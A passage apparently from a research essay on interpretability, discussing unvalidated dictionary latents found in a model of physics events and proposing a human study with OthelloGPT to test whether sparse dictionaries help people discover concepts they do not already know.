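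A labelled probe could have suggested the same network, since it predicted the error well from the same vector. The researchers also say the result is expected from a physics perspective. When they searched for structure they had not specified, they found 207 latents whose activity changed steadily with an event's vertical direction and 61 that varied with its horizontal direction, but none passed validation. Without the strict checks, these latents could have been mistaken for discoveries. The horizontal pattern may reflect an uneven sample of events.

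OthelloGPT would allow a more direct test. Researchers already knew that "mine" and "yours" were the right labels for the discs when they trained dictionaries on the model, but the test could use people who have never heard of that result. One group would get the dictionary and another would get only the model and its games, with the same amount of time. If the first group found the right labels more often, this would be evidence that a dictionary can lead people to a concept they don't already have.
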